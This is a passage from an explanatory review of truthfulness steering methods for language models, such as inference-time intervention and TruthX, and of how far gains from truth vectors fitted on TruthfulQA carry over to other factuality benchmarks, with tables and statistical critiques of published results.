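# Transfer of truthfulness steering from TruthfulQA to other factuality benchmarks

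## TruthfulQA, truth vectors and what counts as transfer

Truthfulness steering is a family of techniques for making a language model's answers more truthful without changing the weights it learned in training. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, which its layers revise one after another before the model produces the next token (a word or a piece of one). Steering methods change the activations while the model is answering, usually by adding a truth vector. This is a direction that points from the activations of false answers towards those of true ones in a set of labelled examples.

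Most published studies took both their labelled examples and their test questions from a single benchmark, TruthfulQA. This is a narrow base because TruthfulQA tests for one kind of error, the popular misconception. A vector that stops a model from repeating superstitions may not improve its recall of dates and capitals. Transfer means that the benefit carries over to other kinds of question, though researchers have used the word for several different experiments.

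### The benchmark and its scores

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The questions are meant to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model produces because people often write them and training on web text therefore rewards them. Lin et al. wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model first.

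The questions are short, with a median of nine words, and each comes with several true and several false reference answers. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a notebook for the company's steering toolkit, includes the typical question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" The true answers include "Nothing happens" and "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system". The false ones include "You grow watermelons in your stomach" and "You have bad dreams".

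Lin and colleagues judge answers by literal truth and count a claim as false if it is true only within a tradition, such as astrology. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truth. They therefore also judge whether each answer is informative.

TruthfulQA has two tracks and presents generation as the main one. In the generation track, the model writes a sentence and a judge labels it. The researchers who created the benchmark did the labeling themselves at first, but later studies mostly use a judge model, which is a language model fine-tuned to give the same labels. In the multiple-choice track, the model writes nothing. The tester feeds in each reference answer and computes the probability the model assigns to it.

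Two scores come out of the multiple-choice track, and an invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a model gives the watermelon answers these probabilities before and after steering:

| Reference answer | Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seeds pass through your digestive system | best true answer | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Nothing happens | true | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| You grow watermelons in your stomach | false | 0.025 | 0.025 |
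| You get sick | false | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| You have bad dreams | false | 0.010 | 0.010 |

MC1 gives a point if the model assigns the best true answer a higher probability than every false answer. Before steering, the best true answer is less likely than the false answer about a stomach full of watermelons (0.020 against 0.025), so the question scores 0. After steering, it is the most likely and the question scores 1. MC2 is the share of the total probability that falls on true answers, and it rises only from 50% (0.050/0.100) to about 53% (0.056/0.106). The same small change in probabilities therefore affects MC1 much more than MC2. Testers also choose whether to adjust for answer length, which readers rarely see. IBM divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens so that short answers have no built-in advantage.

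Generated answers usually get a score called True\*Info, the share of answers judged true multiplied by the share judged informative. This can differ from the share of answers that are both. If eight of ten answers are true and five are informative, True\*Info is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. But if the two false answers are informative, as confident errors tend to be, only three of the ten are both true and informative. When prompted to be truthful, the GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues tested gave 58.1% true answers and 63.3% informative ones, for a product of 36.8%. Only 21.4% of its answers were both, because many of the true ones were uninformative. The two figures are close when almost every answer is informative, but a steering method that works partly by making a model more reticent will look somewhat better on True\*Info than on the share of answers that are both true and informative.

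That GPT-3 run was the most truthful that Lin and colleagues found in 2021, while a person with internet access gave true answers 94% of the time. Models have since closed much of the gap. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) introduced a two-option version to address a weakness in the old multiple-choice format. They thought the best model they tested on it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level.

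### Inference-time intervention

Most of the transfer literature descends from one method. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta. They found that a simple classifier using the model's activations could separate true answers from false ones much more reliably than the model could produce true ones. They put the gap at 40 percentage points. This overstates the classifier's advantage, since it would get half its answers right by guessing, but it led them to the idea that the model has information its output does not reflect, and that changing the activations slightly might bring it out.

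Inference-time intervention, or ITI, does this in six steps.

1. Li and colleagues break TruthfulQA up by answer. This yields 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false.
2. They run every pair through the model and record the output of each attention head at the last token. Attention heads are the parallel units in a transformer layer that move information between tokens; LLaMA-7B has 32 in each of 32 layers, or 1,024 in all.
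3. For each head they train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from that head's output alone. Four fifths of the pairs serve for training and one fifth for validation. Many heads do no better than chance. The best one reaches 83.3%.
4. They rank the heads by validation accuracy, keep the top K and leave the rest alone.
5. For each head they keep, they subtract the average activation on false answers from the average on true answers. This gives the mean-difference direction, which the paper calls "mass mean shift". They also measure how widely activations spread along it, as a standard deviation.
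6. While the model writes its answer, they add the direction to the head's output at every token, scaled by the standard deviation and by a multiplier, alpha.

In symbols, let $a_{l,h}$ be what head $h$ in layer $l$ would ordinarily put out at the current token. ITI replaces it with

$$a'_{l,h} = a_{l,h} + \alpha\,\sigma_{l,h}\,\theta_{l,h}$$

Here $\theta_{l,h}$ is the unit direction for that head, $\sigma_{l,h}$ the standard deviation of activations along it, and $\alpha$ the strength. For heads outside the top K, $\theta_{l,h}$ is zero. The rest of the layer is unchanged. It maps each head's output back to the model's full width with a fixed matrix and adds the results to the layer's input vector.

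The added term is the same for every question, whether the user asks about watermelon seeds or the Treaty of Utrecht. Summed over heads, it is one constant vector per layer, and Li and colleagues point out that it can be written into the model's bias terms in advance.

For LLaMA-7B, a search using 81 TruthfulQA questions gave K = 48 and alpha = 15. Fifteen standard deviations is a large shift, but a shift of twenty in random directions only raised True\*Info from 30.5% to 31.2%. Along the truth directions, the score rises with strength and then falls as the model answers "I have no comment" more often.

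How well steering works depends on the direction chosen. Steering along the probe's weight vector, which best separates true from false, brought True\*Info to 34.8%, while steering along the simpler mean-difference direction brought it to 42.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. An accurate probe in other studies may therefore not be good evidence that steering will work.

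ITI's headline results date from 2023 and concern small models. Fitted on 5% of the questions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's True\*Info from 30.5% to 43.5%. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, it raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The Alpaca result comes from a different protocol, which fits ITI on half of the questions, tests it on the other half and then swaps the halves. The extra data does not seem to explain Alpaca's larger gain, because LLaMA-7B reached only 42.3% under the same protocol.

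Other results in the paper are less favorable to ITI. Putting a few sample questions and answers in the prompt, without steering, took LLaMA-7B to 49.5%, and adding ITI raised that by only two points. Steering also increased the model's loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.48. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, going from 25.7% to 25.9%, in the same experiment where the generated answers improved by 13 points. The generation and multiple-choice tracks can therefore give different results for the same intervention on the same questions, even before it is tested on a new dataset.

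Several groups have developed variants of this approach. *Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps ITI's formula but trains several mutually perpendicular probes on each head, and reads activations at random points in the answer instead of always at the end. *TruthX* (2024) uses an auto-encoder, a network that compresses activations and rebuilds them, to separate a text's meaning from its truthfulness so that the edit can change only the truthfulness. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applies the general idea to honesty, harmlessness and other concepts. It finds a direction using contrasting inputs, then uses that direction to control the model.

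Some of these changes can affect which heads appear to encode truth. When Chen and colleagues moved the reading point from the last token to random positions, only about 40% of the 48 highest-ranked heads stayed the same, even though the model and the questions had not changed.

### Four experiments under one name

Suppose somebody reports that a truth vector generalises. The claim could rest on any of four experiments, and they support quite different conclusions.

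**New questions from TruthfulQA** are the least demanding test of transfer. Li and colleagues' two-way split is a test of this kind, and it rules out the possibility that the vector merely encodes the answers to particular questions. But the fitting and test questions share their authors, style and purpose, and some are nearly identical. TruthfulQA has both "Where does it rain literally all the time?" and "Where does it never ever stop raining?", with the same reference answer, and a random split can easily put one in the fitting set and the other in the test set. Not every published figure meets even this standard. IBM's notebook reports a rise in MC1 from 27.5% to 34.0%, but it fits on 797 of the 817 questions and then scores all 817. Lin and colleagues meant the benchmark for models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that scores obtained with its examples in the prompt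 would overstate truthfulness on real tasks.

**A new dataset with everything frozen.** In zero-shot transfer, the tester takes the heads, directions and steering strength from TruthfulQA and applies them unchanged to other datasets. This experiment matters most to anyone who wants to release a model with a vector built in, because they cannot know what people will ask. Li and colleagues tried it on three datasets and found modest gains when measured by multiple choice.

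Two related experiments are easy to mistake for tests of whether a fixed direction found with TruthfulQA helps on other benchmarks. *TruthFlow* (2025) reports strong transfer to unseen domains, but the method trains a small network to compute a new correction for every question, so its success provides little evidence about a single fixed direction. Zou and colleagues tested transfer to TruthfulQA rather than from it. They extracted vectors from Alpaca's instruction data by prompting the model for truthful and untruthful answers, then steered on TruthfulQA. With a fixed vector, MC1 rose from 31.0% to 34.1% on the 7B chat version of LLaMA-2 and from 35.9% to 42.4% on the 13B version, so one can find a helpful direction without TruthfulQA.

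If the tester **derives a new direction from labelled examples in the new dataset**, a good result shows that the recipe works there but doesn't test the old vector. Zou and colleagues did something similar when they extracted a separate truth direction for each of several question-answering benchmarks, though in that experiment they used the directions to pick out correct answers and did not steer. A milder version keeps the directions and retunes only alpha. Because the tester can then set alpha close to zero, the test can't reveal the most interesting kind of failure, in which steering makes answers worse.

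**A new model.** A vector for the 14th layer and 18th head of LLaMA-7B has no meaning in a model with a different architecture, so researchers have to refit it, and they nearly always do so on TruthfulQA again. Chen and colleagues got gains on five 7B models, all from the LLaMA line, including a rise in True\*Info from 58.6% to 76.7% on Llama 2-Chat. The repository for *TruthX* gives an average improvement of 20% over 13 models, also on TruthfulQA. Results like these are good evidence that researchers can repeat the procedure, but they don't measure whether a steered model does better on any other kind of question.

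Studies sometimes change the model and the dataset at once. When such a test fails, researchers can't tell which change caused the failure unless they also run the steered model on TruthfulQA.

### How the other datasets differ

Studies repeatedly use five kinds of test as transfer targets. Li and colleagues used Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU, and later work has used HaluEval and biography writing.

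| Dataset | Contents | Form of answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite misconceptions | one sentence | repeating a common falsehood |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 real Google queries, with answers and supporting Wikipedia pages | a name, date or phrase | not recalling the fact |
| TriviaQA | about 95,000 question-and-answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts | a name or phrase | not recalling the fact |
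| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | one option out of four | missing knowledge or poor reasoning |
| HaluEval, question-answering part | a question, a passage, a right answer and a hallucinated one | usually a choice between the two answers | preferring the invented answer |
| Biography tasks | names of people | a paragraph or more | mixing invented details with true ones |

The table hides some carpentry. Natural Questions and TriviaQA supply true answers only, so a multiple-choice test needs someone to make up the false ones; Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write the most plausible falsehood it could. They also ran both datasets closed-book, which means that the model answers from memory with no documents to consult. For HaluEval the false answers come ready-made. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* (2024), for instance, samples 300 of its cases and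 counts the model as hallucinating whenever it gives the invented answer a higher probability than the right one. (TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, advises against using HaluEval at all.)

The most important difference is that TruthfulQA tests for misconceptions, while trivia benchmarks test recall. The wrong answer to a TruthfulQA question is popular, and the model's training data may well include the right one too. A trivia question often has no popular wrong answer, and the model either has learned the fact or hasn't. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each of their questions to turn it into plain trivia or common sense while keeping its form. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions, even though the larger models of 2021 generally did worse on the originals.

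A constant steering vector is the same for every question, so it cannot supply a fact the model lacks. It can shift the balance between answers the model already finds likely to some degree, so it may help on recall questions where the model gives the correct answer some probability but a plausible wrong answer more. This suggests that steering will help less on Natural Questions than on TruthfulQA, though it may still help. The wider research on truth directions is compatible with this. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the encoding as generally robust for frequent, simple facts, though it can shift when a sentence contains a negation and may pick up features of the dataset. Negation is common in TruthfulQA, where a great many true answers take the form "nothing happens" or "there is no such place".

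Benchmarks also differ in how they score a model that declines to answer. Chen and colleagues report their results for Llama 2-Chat question by question, and in one small category steering corrected four answers out of eight. Three of those four corrections replaced a wrong name with "I have no comment". TruthfulQA counts that reply as true, and the prompt in those experiments tells the model to give it unless it is completely certain. On Natural Questions or TriviaQA, under the ordinary rule that an answer must match the reference, the same reply is wrong. A vector that makes the model more cautious could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score and lower its score on the other benchmarks without changing what it knows.

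Benchmarks also differ in answer length. Lin and colleagues warn that TruthfulQA does not cover long-form writing, and that a good score on it does not show that a model will be equally truthful on other tasks, though they expect some carry-over. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* states more bluntly that the benchmark covers only a narrow aspect of truthfulness. ITI takes its directions from the end of short, finished answers, each wholly true or wholly false. When a model writes a biography, which contains dozens of separate claims, ITI applies those directions at every token. Scorers usually split such a text into single facts and check each one, so the score is the percentage of claims that are supported. A model can raise it by getting more facts right or by writing fewer and safer claims.

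## Transfer tests scored by multiple choice

The paper that introduced ITI also contains the first zero-shot transfer test. Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU using the vectors and settings from TruthfulQA, without adjusting the prompts. Most later groups copied this design, so its peculiarities also affect their results.

### The first test

For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, Li and colleagues paired each true answer with one false answer generated by GPT-4. They counted a success when LLaMA-7B assigned a higher probability to the true answer. MMLU already has four options per question, so they used a standard public testing program for it.

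With steering, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU.

Li and colleagues say that the gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA are not large, but that ITI at least does not seem to hurt performance on new data and "may at least partially transfer" to other types of truthfulness. They see a stronger improvement on MMLU, which they attribute to its questions being more similar to TruthfulQA's. The MMLU gain is larger only in relative terms, since Natural Questions gained 4.7 percentage points and MMLU gained 4.5. Li and colleagues rank testing on other datasets, ideally in realistic chats, as the most important direction for future work.

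On Natural Questions, LLaMA-7B chose between two answers, so chance accuracy was 50%. Before steering, the model scored below chance because it chose GPT-4's falsehoods more often than the correct answers. After steering, it scored about 50%. The gain could therefore come from a vector that only scrambled the model's preferences, since that would also raise its accuracy towards 50%.

Scrambling doesn't explain the gains on the other two datasets, however. It would have lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 89.6% towards 50%, and on MMLU towards the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but both rose. Although the TriviaQA gain is the smallest of the three, it is better evidence of transfer than the larger gain on Natural Questions. Li and colleagues steered along random directions on TruthfulQA and found almost no effect. The same control on Natural Questions would have shown how much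 of the 4.7-point gain depends on the truth directions.

### How large a gain has to be

A score on 3,610 questions depends partly on which questions happen to be in the set. The standard error measures this. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.466 \times 0.534}{3610}} \approx 0.0083$$

or about 0.8 percentage points. ITI's gain on Natural Questions is more than five times that. A stricter comparison allows for error in both scores, before and after steering. If the two were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points, and 4.7 points would still be four times as large. A gain of 0.4 points, which is what one later study found, would be well within the noise.

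TriviaQA is much larger, with 95,000 question-answer pairs. Even a tenth of them would give a standard error of 0.3 points, so a 1.5-point rise on a sample of that size would also be hard to attribute to chance.

These calculations are too pessimistic in one respect, because the two scores are not independent. The steered and unsteered models answer the same questions, and most questions that are hard for one are hard for the other. Only the questions on which the outcome changes carry any information about steering. Let $b$ be the number that go from wrong to right and $c$ the number that go from right to wrong. The gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

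$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose steering changed the outcome on a tenth of the Natural Questions items, improving 265 and worsening 96. The gain would be 4.7 points with a standard error of 0.5 points, less than half the 1.2 points above.

Pairing the steered and unsteered answers to each question matters most when the gain is small. On Natural Questions, 0.4 points is about 14 questions. If steering corrected 27 answers and spoiled 13, the gain would be a little over two standard errors and probably real. If it corrected 207 and spoiled 193, the same gain would be under one standard error. The published transfer tables give only the total scores with and without steering, so a reader cannot tell these cases apart.

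The standard error also doesn't account for which random part of TruthfulQA was used to fit the vector. A different part would produce a somewhat different vector, with different transfer scores.

### Later tests on the same datasets

The gain of 0.4 points comes from Truth Forest, the variant of ITI with several perpendicular probes per head. Chen and colleagues tested it on Natural Questions, again with false answers from GPT-4, and accuracy rose from 43.9% to 44.3%. They describe this as a slight improvement that shows potential to generalise. Truth Forest had clearly beaten ITI on generated answers in TruthfulQA (a True\*Info of 50.2% against 42.1% in their own runs), but this did not lead to better transfer.

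*Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) uses several directions, each from a different cluster of TruthfulQA questions, and steers more strongly when a probe scores the current activations as less truthful. Carried over from TruthfulQA without retuning, the method raised LLaMA-7B's score from 50.6% to 52.5% on Natural Questions and from 35.0% to 36.9% on MMLU. The Natural Questions gain is in the same direction as ITI's, but it is about 1.5 standard errors, treating the two scores as independent, and would not be convincing alone.

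All three papers mainly use LLaMA-7B and describe the same scoring procedure for Natural Questions, but their unsteered baselines are 43.9%, 46.6% and 50.6%. This 6.7-point spread is wider than any gain they report. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation when the questions are the same. The false answers are the most likely cause, since the tests would differ slightly if each group had GPT-4 generate its own set. Different prompts could also contribute. Each method can still be compared with the baseline in its own paper, but comparing gains across papers is not a safe way to rank the methods.

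Two papers ran ITI on a newer model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and they disagree about TriviaQA. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, report MC2, the share of probability on true answers. ITI raised it from 49.54% to 56.50% on Natural Questions and from 61.22% to 66.49% on TriviaQA. Their own method did slightly better, at 59.25% and 67.55%. It watches the activations as the model writes, and when probes suggest that the answer is going wrong, it goes back ten tokens and regenerates them with steering switched on. (MC2 is an average of shares rather than of hits and misses, but its standard error can't exceed the one for accuracy, so the Natural Questions gains are well outside the noise.)

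*TruthX*, by contrast, reports that ITI raised the score on Natural Questions from 54.90% to 57.83% but lowered it on TriviaQA from 66.75% to 65.95%. The TruthX method reached 59.60% on Natural Questions and left the TriviaQA score almost unchanged at 66.79%.

The two groups used different scoring rules and also tested different versions of ITI. The version Cheng and colleagues tested raised MC2 on TruthfulQA from 51.1% to 57.2%. *TruthX* tested a model that Li and colleagues had published with the steering built in, and its TruthfulQA scores barely changed. MC1 stayed at 34.64% and True\*Info rose from 31.90% to 32.44%. Since this version gave little benefit on TruthfulQA that could transfer, the TriviaQA result in *TruthX* is weak evidence against transfer.

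Cheng and colleagues also report results on six other multiple-choice tasks, where their method gained nearly 14 points on average. They searched for thresholds and strengths separately on those tasks, so these are not transfer results. ITI left the MMLU score unchanged at 60.2% in that comparison.

### Comparison with training on the target dataset

A 2026 paper shows how much a method loses by coming from TruthfulQA. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization*, train small networks that choose the heads and adjust the steering vector for each question. They trained them on TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA in turn and tested each version on all three datasets, using LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The gains in MC1, in percentage points, were:

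| Trained on | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +24.2 | +5.2 | +3.7 |
| Natural Questions | +6.2 | +17.2 | +8.8 |
| TriviaQA | +7.6 | +6.7 | +14.5 |

Every entry is positive, and Liao and colleagues take this as evidence that the method learns general patterns of factual reasoning. But training on TruthfulQA gave only 30% of the gain on Natural Questions that training on Natural Questions itself gave, and about a quarter of the possible gain on TriviaQA. For both datasets, training on the other trivia dataset helped more than training on TruthfulQA.

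*CHAIR* (2025), which uses a trained hallucination classifier instead of a steering vector, shows a similar loss. With Llama-3, training the classifier on TruthfulQA raised MMLU accuracy by 2 points, compared with 11 points for training on MMLU. The loss was much smaller in the opposite direction. Training on MMLU raised TruthfulQA MC1 by 9 points, compared with 11 for training on TruthfulQA. The paper does not explain this asymmetry.

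Neither study tests a constant vector, which can learn less about a dataset than their networks and classifiers can. The next table therefore compares methods like theirs with simpler ones. It gives the change in multiple-choice score, in percentage points, for methods fitted on TruthfulQA.

| Source | Method | Model | TruthfulQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
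| Li and colleagues | ITI | LLaMA-7B | +0.2 to +3.1 | +4.7 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Truth Forest | LLaMA-7B | +3.2 | +0.4 | – | – |
| *Adaptive Activation Steering* | several directions, varying strength | LLaMA-7B | +3.5 | +1.9 | – | +1.9 |
| *TruthX* | ITI, published model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | +2.9 | −0.8 | – |
| *TruthX* | TruthX | Llama-2-7B-Chat | +19.6 | +4.7 | 0.0 | – |
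| Cheng and colleagues (MC2) | ITI | Llama-2-7B-Chat | +6.1 | +7.0 | +5.3 | – |
| Cheng and colleagues (MC2) | steering with backtracking | Llama-2-7B-Chat | +15.5 | +9.7 | +6.3 | – |
| Liao and colleagues | vector adjusted per question | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | +24.2 | +5.2 | +3.7 | – |

All eight changes on Natural Questions are positive, which would be unlikely if steering had no effect on this kind of test. But the size of a method's TruthfulQA gain is a poor predictor of the other results in its row. Methods that gain 15 to 24 points on TruthfulQA gain between a fifth and two thirds as much on Natural Questions, so much of the elaborate methods' added gain seems to be specific to TruthfulQA.

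Plain ITI, by contrast, gained at least as much on Natural Questions as on TruthfulQA's own multiple-choice track in all three tests. This may be partly because the true answer has to beat only one false answer on Natural Questions, while for MC1 on TruthfulQA it has to beat all of them, about four per question. But the published ITI model gained nearly three points on Natural Questions and nothing on TruthfulQA, so it is hard to call its gain the transfer of a TruthfulQA benefit. Steering may be changing something else that helps in a two-way choice, such as the model's preference for one style of answer.

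### FACTOR

FACTOR is a multiple-choice benchmark without questions. The model gets the beginning of a passage and several possible continuations, only one of which is factually correct, and succeeds if it assigns that one the highest probability. The Wiki part has 2,994 examples, the News part has 1,036, and there is also an Expert part. Since the task is to continue ordinary prose, FACTOR is further from TruthfulQA in form than the trivia datasets are.

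*TruthX* tests its TruthfulQA-trained editor and the published ITI model on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* reports results for TruthX on the base version, which has had no chat training.

| Model | News | Expert | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 64.67 | 64.83 | 56.95 |
| with ITI | 53.28 | 51.69 | 43.82 |
| with TruthX | 65.83 | 65.25 | 57.18 |
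| Llama-2-7B | 72.20 | – | 58.65 |
| with TruthX | 63.70 | – | 62.26 |

ITI lowers the chat model's score by between 11 and 13 points on both the News and Wiki parts of FACTOR. The standard error is about 1.5 points on News and 0.9 on Wiki, so the drop is too large to be noise. It is the clearest harm in any of the multiple-choice tests, and a test on trivia questions alone would have missed it. The same model gained next to nothing on TruthfulQA, so its only clear benefit from ITI is 2.9 points on Natural Questions. One plausible cause of the drop is that ITI makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, as Li and colleagues had already measured on web pages, and FACTOR measures that skill.

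TruthX does not harm the chat model, but its gains on that model are too small to distinguish from zero. On FACTOR's News part, the gain of 1.2 points is less than one standard error. These figures are more consistent with the paper's claim that TruthX leaves performance on new domains intact than with its claim of an improvement on News.

On the base model, TruthX loses 8.5 points on News and gains 3.6 on Wiki. Both changes are too big to be sampling error alone. The two rows share a base model, because the fine-tuning study used the Llama-2-7b-hf checkpoint and downloaded the TruthX editor trained for it. The study suggests that TruthX overfits to TruthfulQA. That could explain the loss on News but not the gain on Wiki, and it does not explain why the chat model shows neither change.

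The same study mislabels a row of ITI results. It lists "LLaMA-7B + ITI" at 53.28 on News and 43.82 on Wiki, next to an unsteered LLaMA-7B at 58.40 and 58.55. The row's News, Wiki and TruthfulQA scores match those *TruthX* reports for Llama-2-7B-Chat with ITI to the second decimal, so they almost certainly belong to that model. ITI therefore appears to lose 5 points on News against the LLaMA-7B baseline, when the loss against the Llama-2-7B-Chat baseline is 11.

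### What these tests leave out

In the Natural Questions and TriviaQA tests, people wrote or marked the true answers and GPT-4 wrote the false ones, so the two may differ in length, wording or level of detail as well as in truth. Steering could then raise the score by making the model favor the style of the true answers. An easy check would be to train a classifier on the answers without the questions. If it could identify the false ones, the test would be partly measuring style.

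The same problem could inflate the gains from training on the target dataset. A network trained on Natural Questions with manufactured false answers can learn what such answers look like, and some of this may carry over to TriviaQA, where the false answers are also manufactured. The 17.2 points that Liao and colleagues gained by training and testing on Natural Questions may therefore overstate the achievable gain in truthfulness, and the disadvantage of training on TruthfulQA may be smaller than their table suggests.

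The original test on TriviaQA had little room for improvement because LLaMA-7B already chose the true answer 89.6% of the time without steering. Steering added 1.5 points, which removed about one error in seven. In *TruthX*, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a newer model of the same size, started at only 66.75%. The false answers there were probably harder to reject, which makes those later results more informative about TriviaQA than the first one.

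The largest gap between multiple-choice scoring and ordinary use is that the model never writes an answer. A true answer can score higher than a false one when their probabilities are one in a million and one in two million, even though the model would have written something else. Steering can reverse that ranking without changing the text a user would read. Steering strength may also differ between multiple-choice tests and written answers. TruthX uses a strength of 4.5 for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice track and 1.0 for written answers, so its best multiple-choice scores on that benchmark come from a more heavily edited model than its written answers do.

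A model also cannot decline to answer when the tester has fixed the options in advance. In the TruthX experiments, the published ITI model replied "I have no comment" or something similarly uninformative to 187 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions. Scoring that compares the probabilities of two given answers does not detect such replies.

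## Transfer tests scored on generated short answers

Few studies have tested TruthfulQA vectors on other datasets by having the model write its own answers. The most direct test is in *TruthFlow*, where ITI made the answers worse on all three datasets.

### ITI on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

TruthFlow mainly tests its own method, which computes a separate correction for every question, and includes ITI for comparison. The tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model tuned to follow instructions. The questions came from HaluEval (10,000 questions) and from the Natural Questions and TriviaQA sets that Li and colleagues released with GPT-4's false answers (3,610 questions each). The prompt included an instruction to answer concisely but no documents, not even the passages that HaluEval supplies.

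GPT-4 graded every answer for truth and for informativeness. To judge truth on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, it compared the answer with correct and incorrect reference answers and used its own knowledge if neither matched. On HaluEval, it also received the passage. To judge informativeness, it followed a few graded examples from TruthfulQA. The paper reports True\*Info and the share of answers judged true, so dividing the first by the second gives the share judged informative.

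| Dataset | Steering | True (%) | True\*Info (%) | Informative, derived (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | none | 36.74 | 33.86 | 92.2 |
| | ITI | 25.76 | 16.13 | 62.6 |
| | TruthFlow | 36.82 | 33.87 | 92.0 |
| Natural Questions | none | 57.78 | 50.36 | 87.2 |
| | ITI | 49.22 | 38.07 | 77.3 |
| | TruthFlow | 58.01 | 51.21 | 88.3 |
| TriviaQA | none | 64.02 | 55.43 | 86.6 |
| | ITI | 58.56 | 46.85 | 80.0 |
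| | TruthFlow | 64.90 | 56.49 | 87.0 |

ITI lowered the true share by 11.0 points on HaluEval, 8.6 on Natural Questions and 5.5 on TriviaQA. The smallest drop is nearly five standard errors. On TruthfulQA, ITI had raised this model's true share by only about two points.

Vaguer answers explain only part of the drop in True\*Info. On HaluEval, True\*Info fell from 33.9% to 16.1%, but the lower share of informative answers alone would have reduced it only to 23.0%. On the other two datasets, the lower share of true answers accounts for slightly more than half of the proportional loss.

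The steered model may not have made more false statements, because a non-answer probably lowers both scores here. Under the HaluEval prompt, GPT-4 must reject any answer that is not correct, and the prompts for the other two datasets also include correctness. On Natural Questions, the true share fell by 8.6 points and the informative share by 9.8. On TriviaQA, they fell by 5.5 and 6.6 points. ITI could have caused these drops by turning some correct answers into non-answers while leaving most wrong answers unchanged.

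On HaluEval, the informative share fell much further than the true share. If every true answer was also informative, the share of answers that were informative but false fell from about 55% to 37%. In that case, someone who would rather get no answer than a false one might prefer the steered model. But the totals are also consistent with a small rise in informative but false answers, if GPT-4 marked many uninformative answers as true. The paper doesn't report the individual grades, which could show whether that share rose or fell.

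It is also unclear what the uninformative answers looked like. Some may have been replies like "I have no comment", which steered models often produce, although the prompt did not suggest it. *Adaptive Activation Steering* reports that such replies become more common in larger models. They would make the model less useful. But GPT-4 would also mark garbled text as uninformative, and garbled text would mean the steering was strong enough to damage the model.

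To save money on HaluEval, the researchers had GPT-4 grade three answers at once, always with the unsteered answer first, TruthFlow's second and ITI's last. If GPT-4 tends to grade later answers more harshly, this order hurt ITI's score. ITI also lost on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where GPT-4 graded answers for truth one at a time, so the order cannot explain all of ITI's losses. But it may have exaggerated the drop on HaluEval, which was the largest.

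### How well TruthFlow transferred

The abstract of the version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, claims "strong transferability" for *TruthFlow*, and the paper says that the method "significantly enhances" both scores on the new datasets. Its true share rose by 0.08 percentage points on HaluEval (a net gain of about 8 in 10,000 questions), 0.23 on Natural Questions (about 8 in 3,610) and 0.88 on TriviaQA (about 32 in 3,610).

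The first two gains are indistinguishable from zero, but the third might be real. By the paired calculation used earlier for multiple choice, its net gain of 32 questions reaches two standard errors only if TruthFlow changed the grade on at most about 256 questions, and the paper does not report how many grades changed. On TruthfulQA, the method raised the same model's share of true answers by 12.5 points, so even on TriviaQA only about 7% of the original gain carried over.

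TruthFlow also used different settings for the transfer tests. Its strength was 4.3 on TruthfulQA but 0.5 on HaluEval, 1.5 on Natural Questions and 0.5 on TriviaQA. The researchers say they "slightly tune" the settings because they now trained on all of TruthfulQA instead of half, but the training questions were the same for all three datasets, so this doesn't explain why Natural Questions got three times the strength of the other two. They also moved the intervention by one layer and changed how they filtered the vectors, so the strengths are not exactly comparable, but the reductions are large. A method running at perhaps an eighth of its original strength has little chance to do harm. The appendix doesn't mention a separate set of questions for choosing the strengths, and if the researchers chose them by looking at the test scores, even a useless method would probably show small gains.

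The same paragraph also says that TruthFlow "maintains the LLM's performance" in unseen domains, which is a fairer description of the table.

The retuning also complicates the comparison with ITI. The paper's table of settings covers only TruthFlow, so it is unclear whether ITI kept the steering strength it used on TruthfulQA. If it did, some of TruthFlow's advantage may come from its retuned strength, and only the ITI figures would measure zero-shot transfer.

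### Two results on Natural Questions

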